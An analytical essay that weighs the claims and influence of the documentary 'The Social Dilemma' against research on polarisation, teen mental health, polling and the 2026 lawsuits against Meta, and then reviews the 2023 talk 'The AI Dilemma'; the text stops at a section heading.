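# "The Social Dilemma" and "The AI Dilemma": A Documentary as a Model for AI Advocacy

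## What did "The Social Dilemma" claim, and was it right?

"The Social Dilemma" is an American film in which former employees of Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies warn that social media manipulates its users. Jeff Orlowski directed it, and Netflix released it on 9 September 2020. Its central figure is Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit, with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. In March 2023 Harris and Raskin gave a talk, "The AI Dilemma", that applied the film's way of thinking to artificial intelligence, so the film's accuracy matters to the argument about AI as well as the one about social media.

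While working on Gmail, Harris wrote a presentation about how a few dozen designers were shaping the attention of two billion people, and sent it to 15 or 20 colleagues. By his account in the film, transcribed by Scraps from the Loft (2020), some 400 people were viewing it at once later the next day, and Google's co-founder Larry Page heard about it in three separate meetings, but then nothing happened. Harris quit and started a movement called Time Well Spent, which, according to Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*, got features for more mindful phone use into the iPhone and Android systems. CHT followed in 2018, according to How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024).

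Orlowski, known for the climate documentaries "Chasing Ice" and "Chasing Coral", was at Stanford University at the same time as Harris. He told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that such connections gave him access to technology executives. Vickie Curtis, one of the film's three writers, told a college magazine that the project grew out of a meeting with Harris in January 2018 (Martin, 2021, *The Social Dilemma*). The crew then followed Harris for about a year, according to TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says in *Awareness in Action* that the film features "CHT's core analysis on the race for user attention", so it was not an independent account of the organisation. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 26 January 2020. Orlowski's team revised it in March and April to include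 the pandemic, according to The Social Dilemma's *FAQ*.

### The argument

The film starts with how social media companies make money. Facebook, YouTube and their rivals charge users nothing and make their money from advertising, so their customers are the advertisers. Harris repeats the old line that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, finds this too simple. He says the companies really sell a slight, gradual change in what people do and think.

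Advertisers can reach people only while they are looking at a screen, so the companies compete for users' time and sell it to advertisers. Economists and critics call this market the attention economy. The companies measure engagement, meaning clicks, viewing time and shares, and try to increase it. Tim Kendall, whom Facebook hired in 2006 to work out how it would earn money, says the question they work from is "How much of your life can we get you to give to us?"

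To win that contest, the companies try to predict what each user will respond to. Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, explains that they record everything a user does, including how long the user looks at a picture. They feed these records to a recommendation algorithm, software that predicts which post or video will get a response and shows it next. Raskin says that, contrary to a common belief, Facebook has no interest in giving the data away, because it uses the data to build models of its users, and the company with the best model wins. The apps' design also draws users back. Harris compares dragging a finger down the screen to refresh a feed to playing a slot machine, because something new may or may not appear. Irregular rewards tend to build stubborn habits.

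After describing the business, the film finally turns to its effects on society. It argues that software that learns what holds attention will learn that outrage and fear hold it well, whether or not anyone intended that. Curtis calls the algorithm "radically indifferent" to its users. Orlowski's interviewees trace addiction, teenage distress, political polarisation and disinformation to this one mechanism. The most alarming numbers come from Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, who says that American girls' hospital admissions for self-harm have risen since about 2009, by 62% among those aged 15 to 19 and by 189% among those aged 10 to 14.

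The film alternates its interviews with a drama about a fictional family. Isla, who is 11, becomes depressed after a comment about her looks. Her brother Ben promises to give up his phone for a week, relapses, and gets drawn into an invented political movement, the "Extreme Center", until the police detain him at a rally. Three men in a control room, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, watch Ben through a digital double and decide what to put on his phone. They represent the engagement, growth and advertising goals that Harris attributes to the companies. In one scene they nudge Ben towards a girl he likes, then auction his attention to a hair-wax brand for 3.262 cents.

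### The objections of 2020

Facebook published a rebuttal, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020), in early October. It complained that the film "buries the substance in sensationalism", interviews nobody who currently works at the companies and ignores what they had fixed since 2016. Facebook denied rewarding its News Feed teams for increasing time spent, and pointed to a 2018 ranking change that had cut use by 50 million hours a day. It also said that polarisation is older than Facebook. *Facebook laces into Netflix documentary 'The Social Dilemma'* (Hamilton, 2020) reported that the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski broadly agreed with the rebuttal.

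The complaint about one-sidedness is fair. The rest is hard to reconcile with what Facebook's own staff had written. Four months earlier, the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) had described internal documents, including a 2018 slide that read "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." One team wanted to limit the reach of hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed but cut the weighting by 80% and signalled that he did not want more such proposals.

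Other critics objected to the control room scenes. Wendy Chun, a media scholar whom Mike Masnick quotes in Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation*, argued that the three men feed a fear that real people are reading everyone's data, when software is actually making statistical predictions. Curtis has explained that the writers wanted something more cinematic than talking heads, but he also said "There's no person making this decision", which is much the same point the critics made. The journalist Kantrowitz (2020) pressed Harris on the scenes in *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*. Harris defended the three goals as accurate but called the objection to showing them as men "a fair critique". He said the men were meant in the script to be amoral algorithms.

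Harris says in the film that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared, but in the 1890s doctors warned women that cycling would leave them with a permanently strained "bicycle face". Masnick counts the episode among many moral panics, public alarms out of proportion to the evidence for the threat, and suspects that the alarm over social media is the latest. Harris was using the bicycle to distinguish tools that people pick up when they choose from products designed to draw them back, and that distinction holds despite his historical error. But he cannot use the absence of earlier panics to show that this alarm is different.

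Masnick's larger charge is that the film does to its viewers nearly everything it accuses the platforms of doing. He likens the family scenes to "Reefer Madness", the 1930s anti-cannabis film, because a normal boy turns into a street radical within a week or two. Harris himself provided the best evidence for the charge. His gravest line, "checkmate on humanity", came from a passage about deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries of video or sound. Orlowski's editors left that context out, so viewers hear the line as a verdict on recommendation algorithms. Harris told Kantrowitz that the two dangers were connected, and then conceded the criticism. Changing what a quotation is about is harder to excuse than compressing an argument for a mass audience, which is ordinary filmmaking.

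Defenders replied that the simplification served a purpose. Santa Clara University's review *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity* points out that many heavy users do not realise that algorithms choose the posts in their feeds. Pixel Envy's blog post *'The Social Dilemma' Dilemma* concedes that the film grossly oversimplifies, but judges it close enough to the truth to make some users think twice. Masnick thought the film's failure to discuss Netflix's own recommendation algorithm was a glaring omission. The Social Dilemma team answered that a subscription service earns the same from one hour a week as from ten hours a day. Harris rather undercut this answer when he told Kantrowitz that Netflix and YouTube compete for the same finite attention.

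Critics were mostly right that the film offers too little on remedies. Barnet and Bossio (2020), in *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, thought it was fairly accurate about data collection but found no tangible solution in it. The closing credits offer household advice, such as turning off notifications, which Masnick compared to "just say no" drug campaigns. He was a little harsh, since the film also raises regulation and a tax on data, but it doesn't develop either idea. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* discussed possible solutions with Harris partly to fill that gap.

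### Do ranking algorithms polarise users?

Kantrowitz also asked Harris why conspiracy theories spread on WhatsApp, which carries no advertising and does not rank messages. Harris answered that WhatsApp belongs to Facebook and has its own hooks, such as read receipts that make people feel guilty for not replying. He may be right, but his answer implies that falsehoods can spread without a ranking algorithm.

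Better evidence came from experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as the film would predict. They also saw more political content, more untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Neither their dislike of the other party nor their distance from it on the issues measurably changed. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on polarisation. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people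 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the vote and found an effect on polarisation close to zero.

These results are strong evidence against the film's simplest story, in which the feed radicalises Ben and switching it off would have saved him. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out, though, that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the "normal" feed in the comparison was unusually clean. The results also don't rule out a slower effect, in which the feed changes the society around its users. Experiments on individuals can't measure this, because a person who leaves the ranked feed for three months still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who have spent a decade adapting to it.

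Later research on Twitter, now X, has explained part of the mechanism. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared its engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side. Users said they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days, moving posts that expressed partisan hatred or antidemocratic views up or down. Volunteers' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder when these posts were moved up and warmer when they were moved down. The researchers compare this shift to roughly three years of change in the US population.

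In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues and began following conservative activists. People who switched away from it did not move back, apparently because they kept following the accounts they had found. This asymmetry may help explain why turning off Meta's algorithm did so little. Dislike of the opposing party did not change significantly in either direction.

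Orlowski's interviewees were right that engagement ranking can favour hostile material, and such material does make people a bit more hostile. But the evidence does not support their view that it is the main cause of American polarisation, which was growing decades before social media feeds existed.

### The 64% figure

The website of The Social Dilemma states that algorithms steered 64% of the people who joined extremist groups on Facebook, and credits an "Internal Facebook report, 2018". This statistic seems to show that the film was right.

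The 64% figure is real, but the sentence that cites it contains two errors. Horwitz and Seetharaman trace the figure to a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. By Lee's count, 64% of the times someone joined an extremist group were "due to our recommendation tools", chiefly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The 2018 date comes from a different document, the one with the slide about divisiveness.

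The more serious mistake is treating a share of joins as a share of people. Suppose one enthusiast joins 64 groups by accepting recommendations, while 36 other users each search for a single group and join it. Recommendations then account for 64% of joins but only one of the 37 people. The example is extreme, but Lee noted in the presentation that a small set of hyperactive users had outsized influence in the German groups. "Due to" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that the user arrived through a recommendation, but some of those users would have found the group anyway. Joining a group also doesn't show that anyone's opinions changed.

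The error predates Orlowski's film. A news summary that the Social Science Research Council reposted had already turned joins into "people who joined". Senator Edward Markey correctly quoted the figure to Zuckerberg as a share of joins in October 2020, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-639* records. Zuckerberg did not dispute it, but replied that the vast majority of groups are not extremist and that Facebook had stopped recommending political ones before the election.

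Even correctly stated, the figure is evidence that Facebook helped extremist groups recruit. The company's own researcher had concluded that "Our recommendation systems grow the problem", and colleagues told the Journal that the problem was not confined to Germany. But the figure doesn't measure how many people Facebook turned into extremists, and research on YouTube suggests caution about assuming there were many. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked what Americans watched on YouTube in 2020 and found that the audience for extremist channels was mostly people who already held resentful views about race or gender, and who usually arrived through subscriptions or outside links. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the study can't rule out that the earlier system turned people into extremists.

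### Does social media harm teenagers?

Haidt's hospital figures show that something went wrong for American girls at about the time they got smartphones, but not what it was. Part of the rise also reflects changes in record-keeping. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie (2024) studied New Jersey hospitals and found that new screening and coding rules explain much of the increase in recorded suicidal behaviour among young people. However, suicide deaths also rose, which a change in hospital coding does not explain.

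Surveys that compare heavy and light users find only weak links between use and well-being. Amy Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. An average can hide a badly affected minority, and it doesn't show whether unhappy teenagers go online more. Studies that follow the same children over time are better at showing which comes first, but recent ones have reached conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) found that when American children aged about 9 to 13 increased their use, their depressive symptoms tended to rise a year later, while rising symptoms did not predict more use. A University of Manchester team that followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 reported in early 2026 that it had found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety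 or depression.

Experiments and natural experiments give the clearest evidence of some harm, though mostly among adults. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) used Facebook's staggered opening to American colleges from 2004 and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The ranked feed did not exist yet, so social comparison is a more likely cause than the recommendation algorithm. In 2025 Allcott and colleagues reported that, in their election experiment, leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Both effects are small. The benefit of leaving Instagram appeared mainly among women under 25, the group in the study closest to the girls in Haidt's charts. A harm of that size is worth taking seriously in a product that billions of people use, but it is far too small to account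 for a 189% rise in hospital admissions.

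## Did the film change opinion, behaviour or policy?

The Center for Humane Technology credits "The Social Dilemma" with sparking a global conversation about social media and helping to bring about a major lawsuit against Meta. These claims need different kinds of evidence. A film can attract a large audience that already agrees with it, and viewers who accept its argument may still use their phones as much as before.

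### Who watched it

Netflix announced that 38 million households watched the film in its first 28 days. According to The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more*, only one Netflix documentary had done better, a film about the Watts family murders with 52 million. Until December 2019, Netflix counted a household once someone had played at least 70% of a title, but after that two minutes were enough, according to FlixPatrol's *What are the most-watched Netflix movies and TV shows*. The 38 million therefore includes households that stopped watching after a few minutes, but it also counts each household only once, even if several people watched together.

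CHT gives a larger number, more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries as of 2025, but doesn't say who counted them or how. The figure is plausible, since people kept watching after the first month and many households contain more than one viewer. But CHT helped make the film and still promotes it. CHT also counts viewers, while Netflix counted households, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how the audience grew.

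The film got people talking. In *How Netflix's The Social Dilemma impacted the Big Tech conversation* (2020), Pulsar, a company that sells social media analysis, tracked posts linking technology companies to manipulation or social damage. Such posts had come in bursts all year for unrelated reasons, and in September they rose steeply and centred on the film. Interest held up among most groups but faded within weeks among people who follow technology closely, many of whom found the film naive or sensational. The report came out on 1 October, three weeks after the film's release, so it can't show whether the wider interest lasted.

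CHT itself gained a good deal from the film. The film's team reports in *Impact Highlights*, which covers the period to January 2021, that CHT's podcast became Apple's top technology podcast and that the film brought the organisation new funding. The podcast had 4.6 million downloads by then, though that total includes downloads from before the film. These are the team's own figures, but a hit documentary built around CHT's ideas would likely bring it listeners and donors.

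### What Americans told pollsters

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked US adults several times whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than it does now.

| Pew survey | Share wanting more regulation |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 51% |
| June 2020 | 47% |
| April 2021 | 56% |
| 2022 | 44% |
| February 2024 | 51% |

Netflix released the film between the second and third surveys, and support rose by nine points, but the film probably did not cause the whole rise. Nine points is about 23 million American adults, and the film's 38 million Netflix households were spread around the world. To produce the rise by itself, the film would have had to change the minds of a very large share of its American audience, about half of whom probably agreed already.

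Other events are at least as likely to have moved opinion. Between the two surveys the United States held a bitter presidential election, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the Capitol, and Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts. All of this kept the power of technology companies in the news. Comparing people who had seen the film with people who had not might have shown whether it made a difference, but Pew's figures don't separate the two groups. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who choose to watch a documentary about the harms of social media are probably more worried about them to begin with.

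The rise didn't last either. Pew Research Center's *56% of Americans support more regulation of major technology companies* reported a large increase among liberal Democrats in 2021. In 2022, Pew found that support for more regulation had dropped below its level before the film, with an especially steep fall among conservative Republicans, from 59% to 35%. If the film did cause the rise, its effect either wore off quickly or was too weak to outlast later events.

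Pew also asked what effect social media has on the way things are going in the country. In July 2020, two months before the film's Netflix release, 64% of adults answered "mostly negative", so most Americans already shared the film's general conclusion. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reports the same share for February 2024.

Although the total held steady, the negative share rose from 53% to 59% among Democrats and fell from 78% to 71% among Republicans. The film may have persuaded some Democrats, but many other things could have changed opinion over nearly four years. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, for example, could explain both shifts.

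Americans may dislike social media for reasons other than the film's. Anderson also found that 93% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats thought it likely that the platforms deliberately censor political views they object to. Someone angry about censorship and someone worried about a recommendation algorithm can give Pew the same answer. The film might have changed people's reasons for disliking social media without changing the totals, and the answers to these questions would not show it.

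More recent polls have asked different questions, so they don't extend either series. In May and June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that nearly six in ten adults supported banning under-16s from social media. Yet Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* describes a poll from late 2025 in which 56% opposed any government role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms, and only 32% supported one. Americans seem much more willing to restrict children's access than to let the government supervise the companies. Support for restricting children's access fits the film's story about Isla, the 11-year-old, but a parent could easily have reached that view without seeing the film.

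### Whether viewers changed their habits

Facebook's user totals are a poor test of whether the film changed behaviour. Someone who halves their time on Facebook still counts as a user, new users in one country can offset departures in another, and the pandemic was changing how much time people spent online. A better test would be to randomly assign people to watch either the film or something unrelated, then record what they did over the following weeks. Two groups of researchers have run such experiments on similar material.

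*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three trials of a 20-minute documentary that urges viewers to eat fewer animal products. In each trial, a comparison group watched an unrelated motivational talk. In one, 300 people reported their intentions immediately after the video. Of those who had seen the documentary, 68% said they intended to cut down on meat and animal products, compared with 20% of the comparison group.

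In another trial, Mathur and colleagues contacted 649 participants again after about 12 days to ask what they had been eating. They presented the follow-up as a separate study so that participants would not feel pressure to give a virtuous answer. The documentary's viewers reported eating only a third of an ounce less meat and animal products a week than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A further analysis suggested a reduction among viewers who had paid close attention, but the result was barely statistically significant and depended on an extra assumption.

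The remaining trial tested the documentary under favourable conditions. The participants came from a register of people interested in nutrition research. Viewers could pledge to cut down on particular foods or give them up entirely, and 60% did. They chose a date and a strategy, and a week later the researchers sent them a personal reminder. After two weeks, their reported consumption was still not measurably different from the comparison group's. Only a third of participants completed the follow-up, so this result is less certain than the earlier one.

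Viewers may have meant what they said and then failed to act on it, or they may have said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. Either way, the trials are a reason to distrust what people say they will do just after watching a persuasive film. Someone who finishes "The Social Dilemma" and vows to delete Instagram is in much the same position. Phone habits may be as hard to break as eating habits, and the film argues that companies design their products to make them so.

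The other experiment is closer to the film's subject and gave a more encouraging result. *I Know I'm Being Observed* (Smith, Carson and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 127 people to watch a control video or one of two videos about targeted advertising on Facebook. Both Facebook videos were meant to frighten viewers with a scenario in which job advertisements reached people linked to nearby universities but not those linked to the viewer's own. Both also showed how to change Facebook's advertising settings. One of them also displayed the profile that Facebook had built of the viewer.

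Over the next ten weeks, the videos led people to use those settings more, especially if they had seen their own profile. People who saw the frightening video without the profile were more likely to disengage from Facebook as a whole. Smith and colleagues regard this as a possible drawback because these people lose whatever they valued about the platform, though Harris would presumably count it as a success.

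"The Social Dilemma" resembles that second video more than the personalised one, because it shows an invented boy's digital double rather than the viewer's own. It is therefore reasonable to think that the film led some people to use Facebook less, at least for a while. But the experiment had only about 40 people in each group, and they watched a short, purpose-made video with instructions. This is too little evidence to justify multiplying the effect by 38 million households.

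### Did it lead to the suit against Meta?

In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and other states filed their own suits. They accused the company of designing features that keep children hooked on Facebook and Instagram, and of misleading the public about the risks. CHT says on its website that the states' attorneys general "directly cited" the film as a catalyst for the suit, but it doesn't quote or name any of them.

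In announcing its suit against Meta, the Washington State Office of the Attorney General mentioned "a documentary film featuring warnings from former Meta insiders" who had helped design the features at issue. This is almost certainly "The Social Dilemma", although the announcement doesn't name it. The office listed the film among examples of public scrutiny of Meta, along with congressional hearings and a whistleblower's disclosures. It didn't say that the film had prompted the investigation or the suit.

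The whistleblower was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave internal company documents to The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who helped lead the suit, credited Haugen with a much more direct role. In a PBS NewsHour interview with Sy and Dubnow, he said that several attorneys general were focusing on young people's mental health in the summer of 2021 and that their work accelerated after Haugen's testimony. The transcript also has Weiser mention "the documentary she released", which is probably a slip or a transcription error for the documents Haugen released, rather than a reference to Orlowski's film.

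News organisations have given similar accounts. KTVZ's *Meta has managed to get 33 US states to agree on something* dated the investigation to 2021, after Haugen came forward. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traced the investigation to newspaper reports, first in the Journal, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers.

Haugen's documents also suited the states' case better than any film could. To show that Meta had deceived the public, the states needed evidence of what the company knew about its products and when. Former employees can make such an accusation believable on screen, but the company's own research is much stronger evidence in court.

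Still, the film may have been one of the things that worried the attorneys general. Weiser says they were already concerned in the summer of 2021, before Haugen went public, and by then the film had been on Netflix for most of a year. CHT's ideas also reached Washington's attorney general by another route. The announcement quotes a BBC interview in which Raskin, whom it describes as the original developer of infinite scroll (the feature that keeps loading new posts), compares such designs to "behavioral cocaine." On this evidence, the film was part of the background to the suit, and calling it a catalyst overstates its role.

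CHT also says that the film helped spur the wider federal litigation against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, again without giving evidence. That litigation has gathered thousands of cases since 2022, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). It too began after Haugen's disclosures, so the film's contribution is hard to isolate.

### The cases up to December 2026

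Meta and YouTube lost the most closely watched case to reach a jury. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that they had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million, and a judge later refused to overturn the award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

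A jury in such a case decides whether a company harmed one person. Its verdict is therefore compatible with the small average effects researchers have found, and it doesn't show that social media caused the national rise in self-harm that Haidt describes in the film.

Meta settled with a different plaintiff, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial at the end of October. That left Snap, the company behind Snapchat, to face her and a 16-year-old girl in court, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). The largest sum of the year came from a case on another issue, in which a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

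The states' suit reached trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The payments average at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Ortutay and Chan report that the states will receive about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay a matching amount.

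The changes to the products may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes them. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also silence their notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them, and offer them a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

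Several of these terms address complaints made in the film. Its closing credits advised families to turn off notifications, and Meta must now turn them off for teenagers by default. But the terms protect only users under 18, and Meta can still sell everyone else's attention to advertisers, the practice the film presented as the root of the problem.

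## What did "The AI Dilemma" take from the film, and how have its claims held up?

On 9 March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to an invited audience in San Francisco. The video's description, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, calls the event a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers". ChatGPT was just over three months old, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 five days later. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, introduced the speakers as the people behind "The Social Dilemma". According to a transcript by The Singju Post, he also cited the 100 million viewers that CHT still claims for the film. Raskin had been working since 2017 on a project that uses AI to decode animal communication.

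The talk was about large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, which can write, answer questions and produce code. Raskin explained that a design from 2017, the transformer, lets such a model treat almost anything as a language, including images, sound and brain scans. Researchers in separate fields had therefore started working on the same kind of system, and an advance in one field helped all the others. The speakers nicknamed these systems "Gollems", after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life.

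### The argument

Harris and Raskin started from three rules. The first is that inventing a technology creates new responsibilities. Mass-produced cameras, for example, led the lawyer Louis Brandeis to argue for a right to privacy. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the competitors don't coordinate, because none of them can stop it alone.

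Harris then described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, and said that "humanity lost". Recommendation algorithms are fairly simple AI, he said, but they were enough to cause addiction, polarisation, fake news and the "breakdown of democracy". Second contact is with AI that creates content instead of selecting it, and Harris feared that humanity would lose again.

Harris thought society had lost the first time, with social media, because it acted too late. Teenagers without an Instagram or Snapchat account were already socially excluded, journalists depended on Twitter, and election campaigns ran through social media, so regulating the companies meant disrupting everything that relied on them. He wanted people to act on AI before it became entangled with society in the same way.

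This point about timing is the strongest part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on exactly how much damage social media did. But the evidence on polarisation and mental health is too weak to support a verdict as sweeping as "humanity lost". Harris treated disputed harms as the known result of first contact, then used that result to predict how second contact would go. He was no more cautious three years later, when he told the podcaster Sam Harris (no relation) that "literally everything that we said was going to happen happened", in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026).

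The rule about races is also too strong. Camera makers competed fiercely for a century without tragedy, and cameras were one of the speakers' examples. Competition is dangerous when the winner can make other people bear the harm, so the argument needs evidence that AI companies can do this. The talk did offer some, such as software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio and that criminals were already using for fraud.

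### What carried over from the film

In "The AI Dilemma", Harris and Raskin adapted the main explanation from "The Social Dilemma" by replacing the race for attention with a race to release products as the root cause. Harris pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook had needed four and a half years.

Harris and Raskin again relied on insiders, but most of the talk's sources were anonymous. Harris said in 2026 that friends at AI laboratories had called him in January 2023 to warn that the competition was out of control. On stage he compared this to getting a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944. By his account, he and Raskin interviewed the top 100 people in AI after the calls and presented the results in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The film's witnesses had mostly left their companies and spoke on camera under their own names, so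 viewers knew what Tim Kendall, for example, had done at Facebook and could weigh his account accordingly. People still working at a laboratory had good reason to stay anonymous, but the talk's audience had to trust Harris and Raskin's summary.

The analogy is weakest on how the harm comes about. The film blames algorithms that companies build to maximise engagement for advertisers. Harris conceded that the new models were "not even optimizing for anything particularly". He expected the damage to come from what people could do with them, including scams, blackmail and automated attacks on computer systems. A ban on targeted advertising might weaken the mechanism in the film, but it would not stop criminals from using cloned voices. In both cases companies release products before anyone understands the consequences, but that similarity is much looser than "first contact" and "second contact"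 suggest.

The speakers said they had not come to talk about an AI apocalypse, but they opened with a survey statistic about human extinction and returned to it near the end.

### What they asked for

The main request in "The AI Dilemma" was to slow the public release of large language models. Harris said this was "not about stopping the research". He wanted companies to show that their products were safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft must, instead of leaving the public to prove them dangerous.

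Raskin passed on two proposals that other people had made to him and Harris. A developer would have to check the identity of anyone it gave a model to, and would be liable for the damage if the model leaked. Facebook, for example, had just released a language model to researchers, screening them with what Raskin called a perfunctory form, and within days someone had leaked it onto the internet.

Harris expected the objection that slowing down would let China take the lead. He replied that reckless releases would weaken American society, as he believed social media had. Raskin added that Chinese developers tended to follow American ones, and that openly published models helped them catch up. His point about published models applies less to a service like ChatGPT, which customers can use without getting a copy of the model.

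Within two weeks Harris went further and signed the open letter of 22 March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Its signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training such systems is a central part of AI research, so Harris was now asking for something he had told his audience he wasn't seeking. Raskin and Wozniak also signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused such training.

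### The model of "The Day After"

Harris and Raskin also wanted a televised national discussion among the heads of the laboratories, safety experts and civic leaders. Their model was "The Day After", a television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, and the network followed it with a live panel that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the conservative writer William F. Buckley. Harris showed a clip of the panel and called it an example of democratic debate.

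He was right about the discussion. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) recounts that members of the studio audience asked calm, well-informed questions, and some had taken notes, though commentators had expected panic. Hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

Researchers found much less effect on opinions about nuclear policy. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by telephone before and after the film aired that evening. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war, and no new protest movement followed. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms build-up the film's admirers opposed. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for a nuclear weapons freeze did not change. But some polls had already put that support at around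 eight in ten by 1982, so the film had few people left to persuade.

*The Day After* did change how people felt. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Afterwards, they thought more about nuclear war and more of them intended to help prevent it, especially those who had watched. But they were also less confident that their own actions could make a difference. Many of these changes appeared in people who had not seen the film, which suggests that the publicity mattered too. This is a mixed result for campaigners, since people who feel powerless may not act on their intentions.

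Harris has made larger claims for the film. He told the San Francisco audience that its 1987 broadcast in the Soviet Union had helped the two countries reach a shared understanding of nuclear war. In the 2026 interview he added that the White House had sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a note crediting the film with helping to make the 1986 Reykjavik summit possible. Meyer had said in 2010 that this story was a myth that grew out of a friend's letter. Reagan did write that the film left him "greatly depressed", but according to Overpeck, he responded by speeding up research into missile defence and still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. The film may have affected Reagan more slowly, but it is a doubtful example of a broadcast that changed policy.

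### The talk's own influence

On its web page *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology reports that the talk has had 3.6 million views and that governors and their offices have received briefings. It also credits the talk with bringing ideas such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation and galvanising safety teams inside technology companies.

The number of views is plausible for a widely shared video, and the talk clearly helped Harris reach powerful people. *In the Press*, the Center for Humane Technology's (CHT) list of media coverage, includes versions of the talk at the Summit and Aspen Ideas events in June 2023 and reports on a meeting about AI with President Joe Biden that month. Afterwards, Harris urged NPR listeners to call their members of Congress and demand international regulation (NPR, 2023). However, CHT doesn't name a policy that the talk changed or a safety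 team that it strengthened. Journalists and officials had also been writing about an AI race for years before March 2023.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

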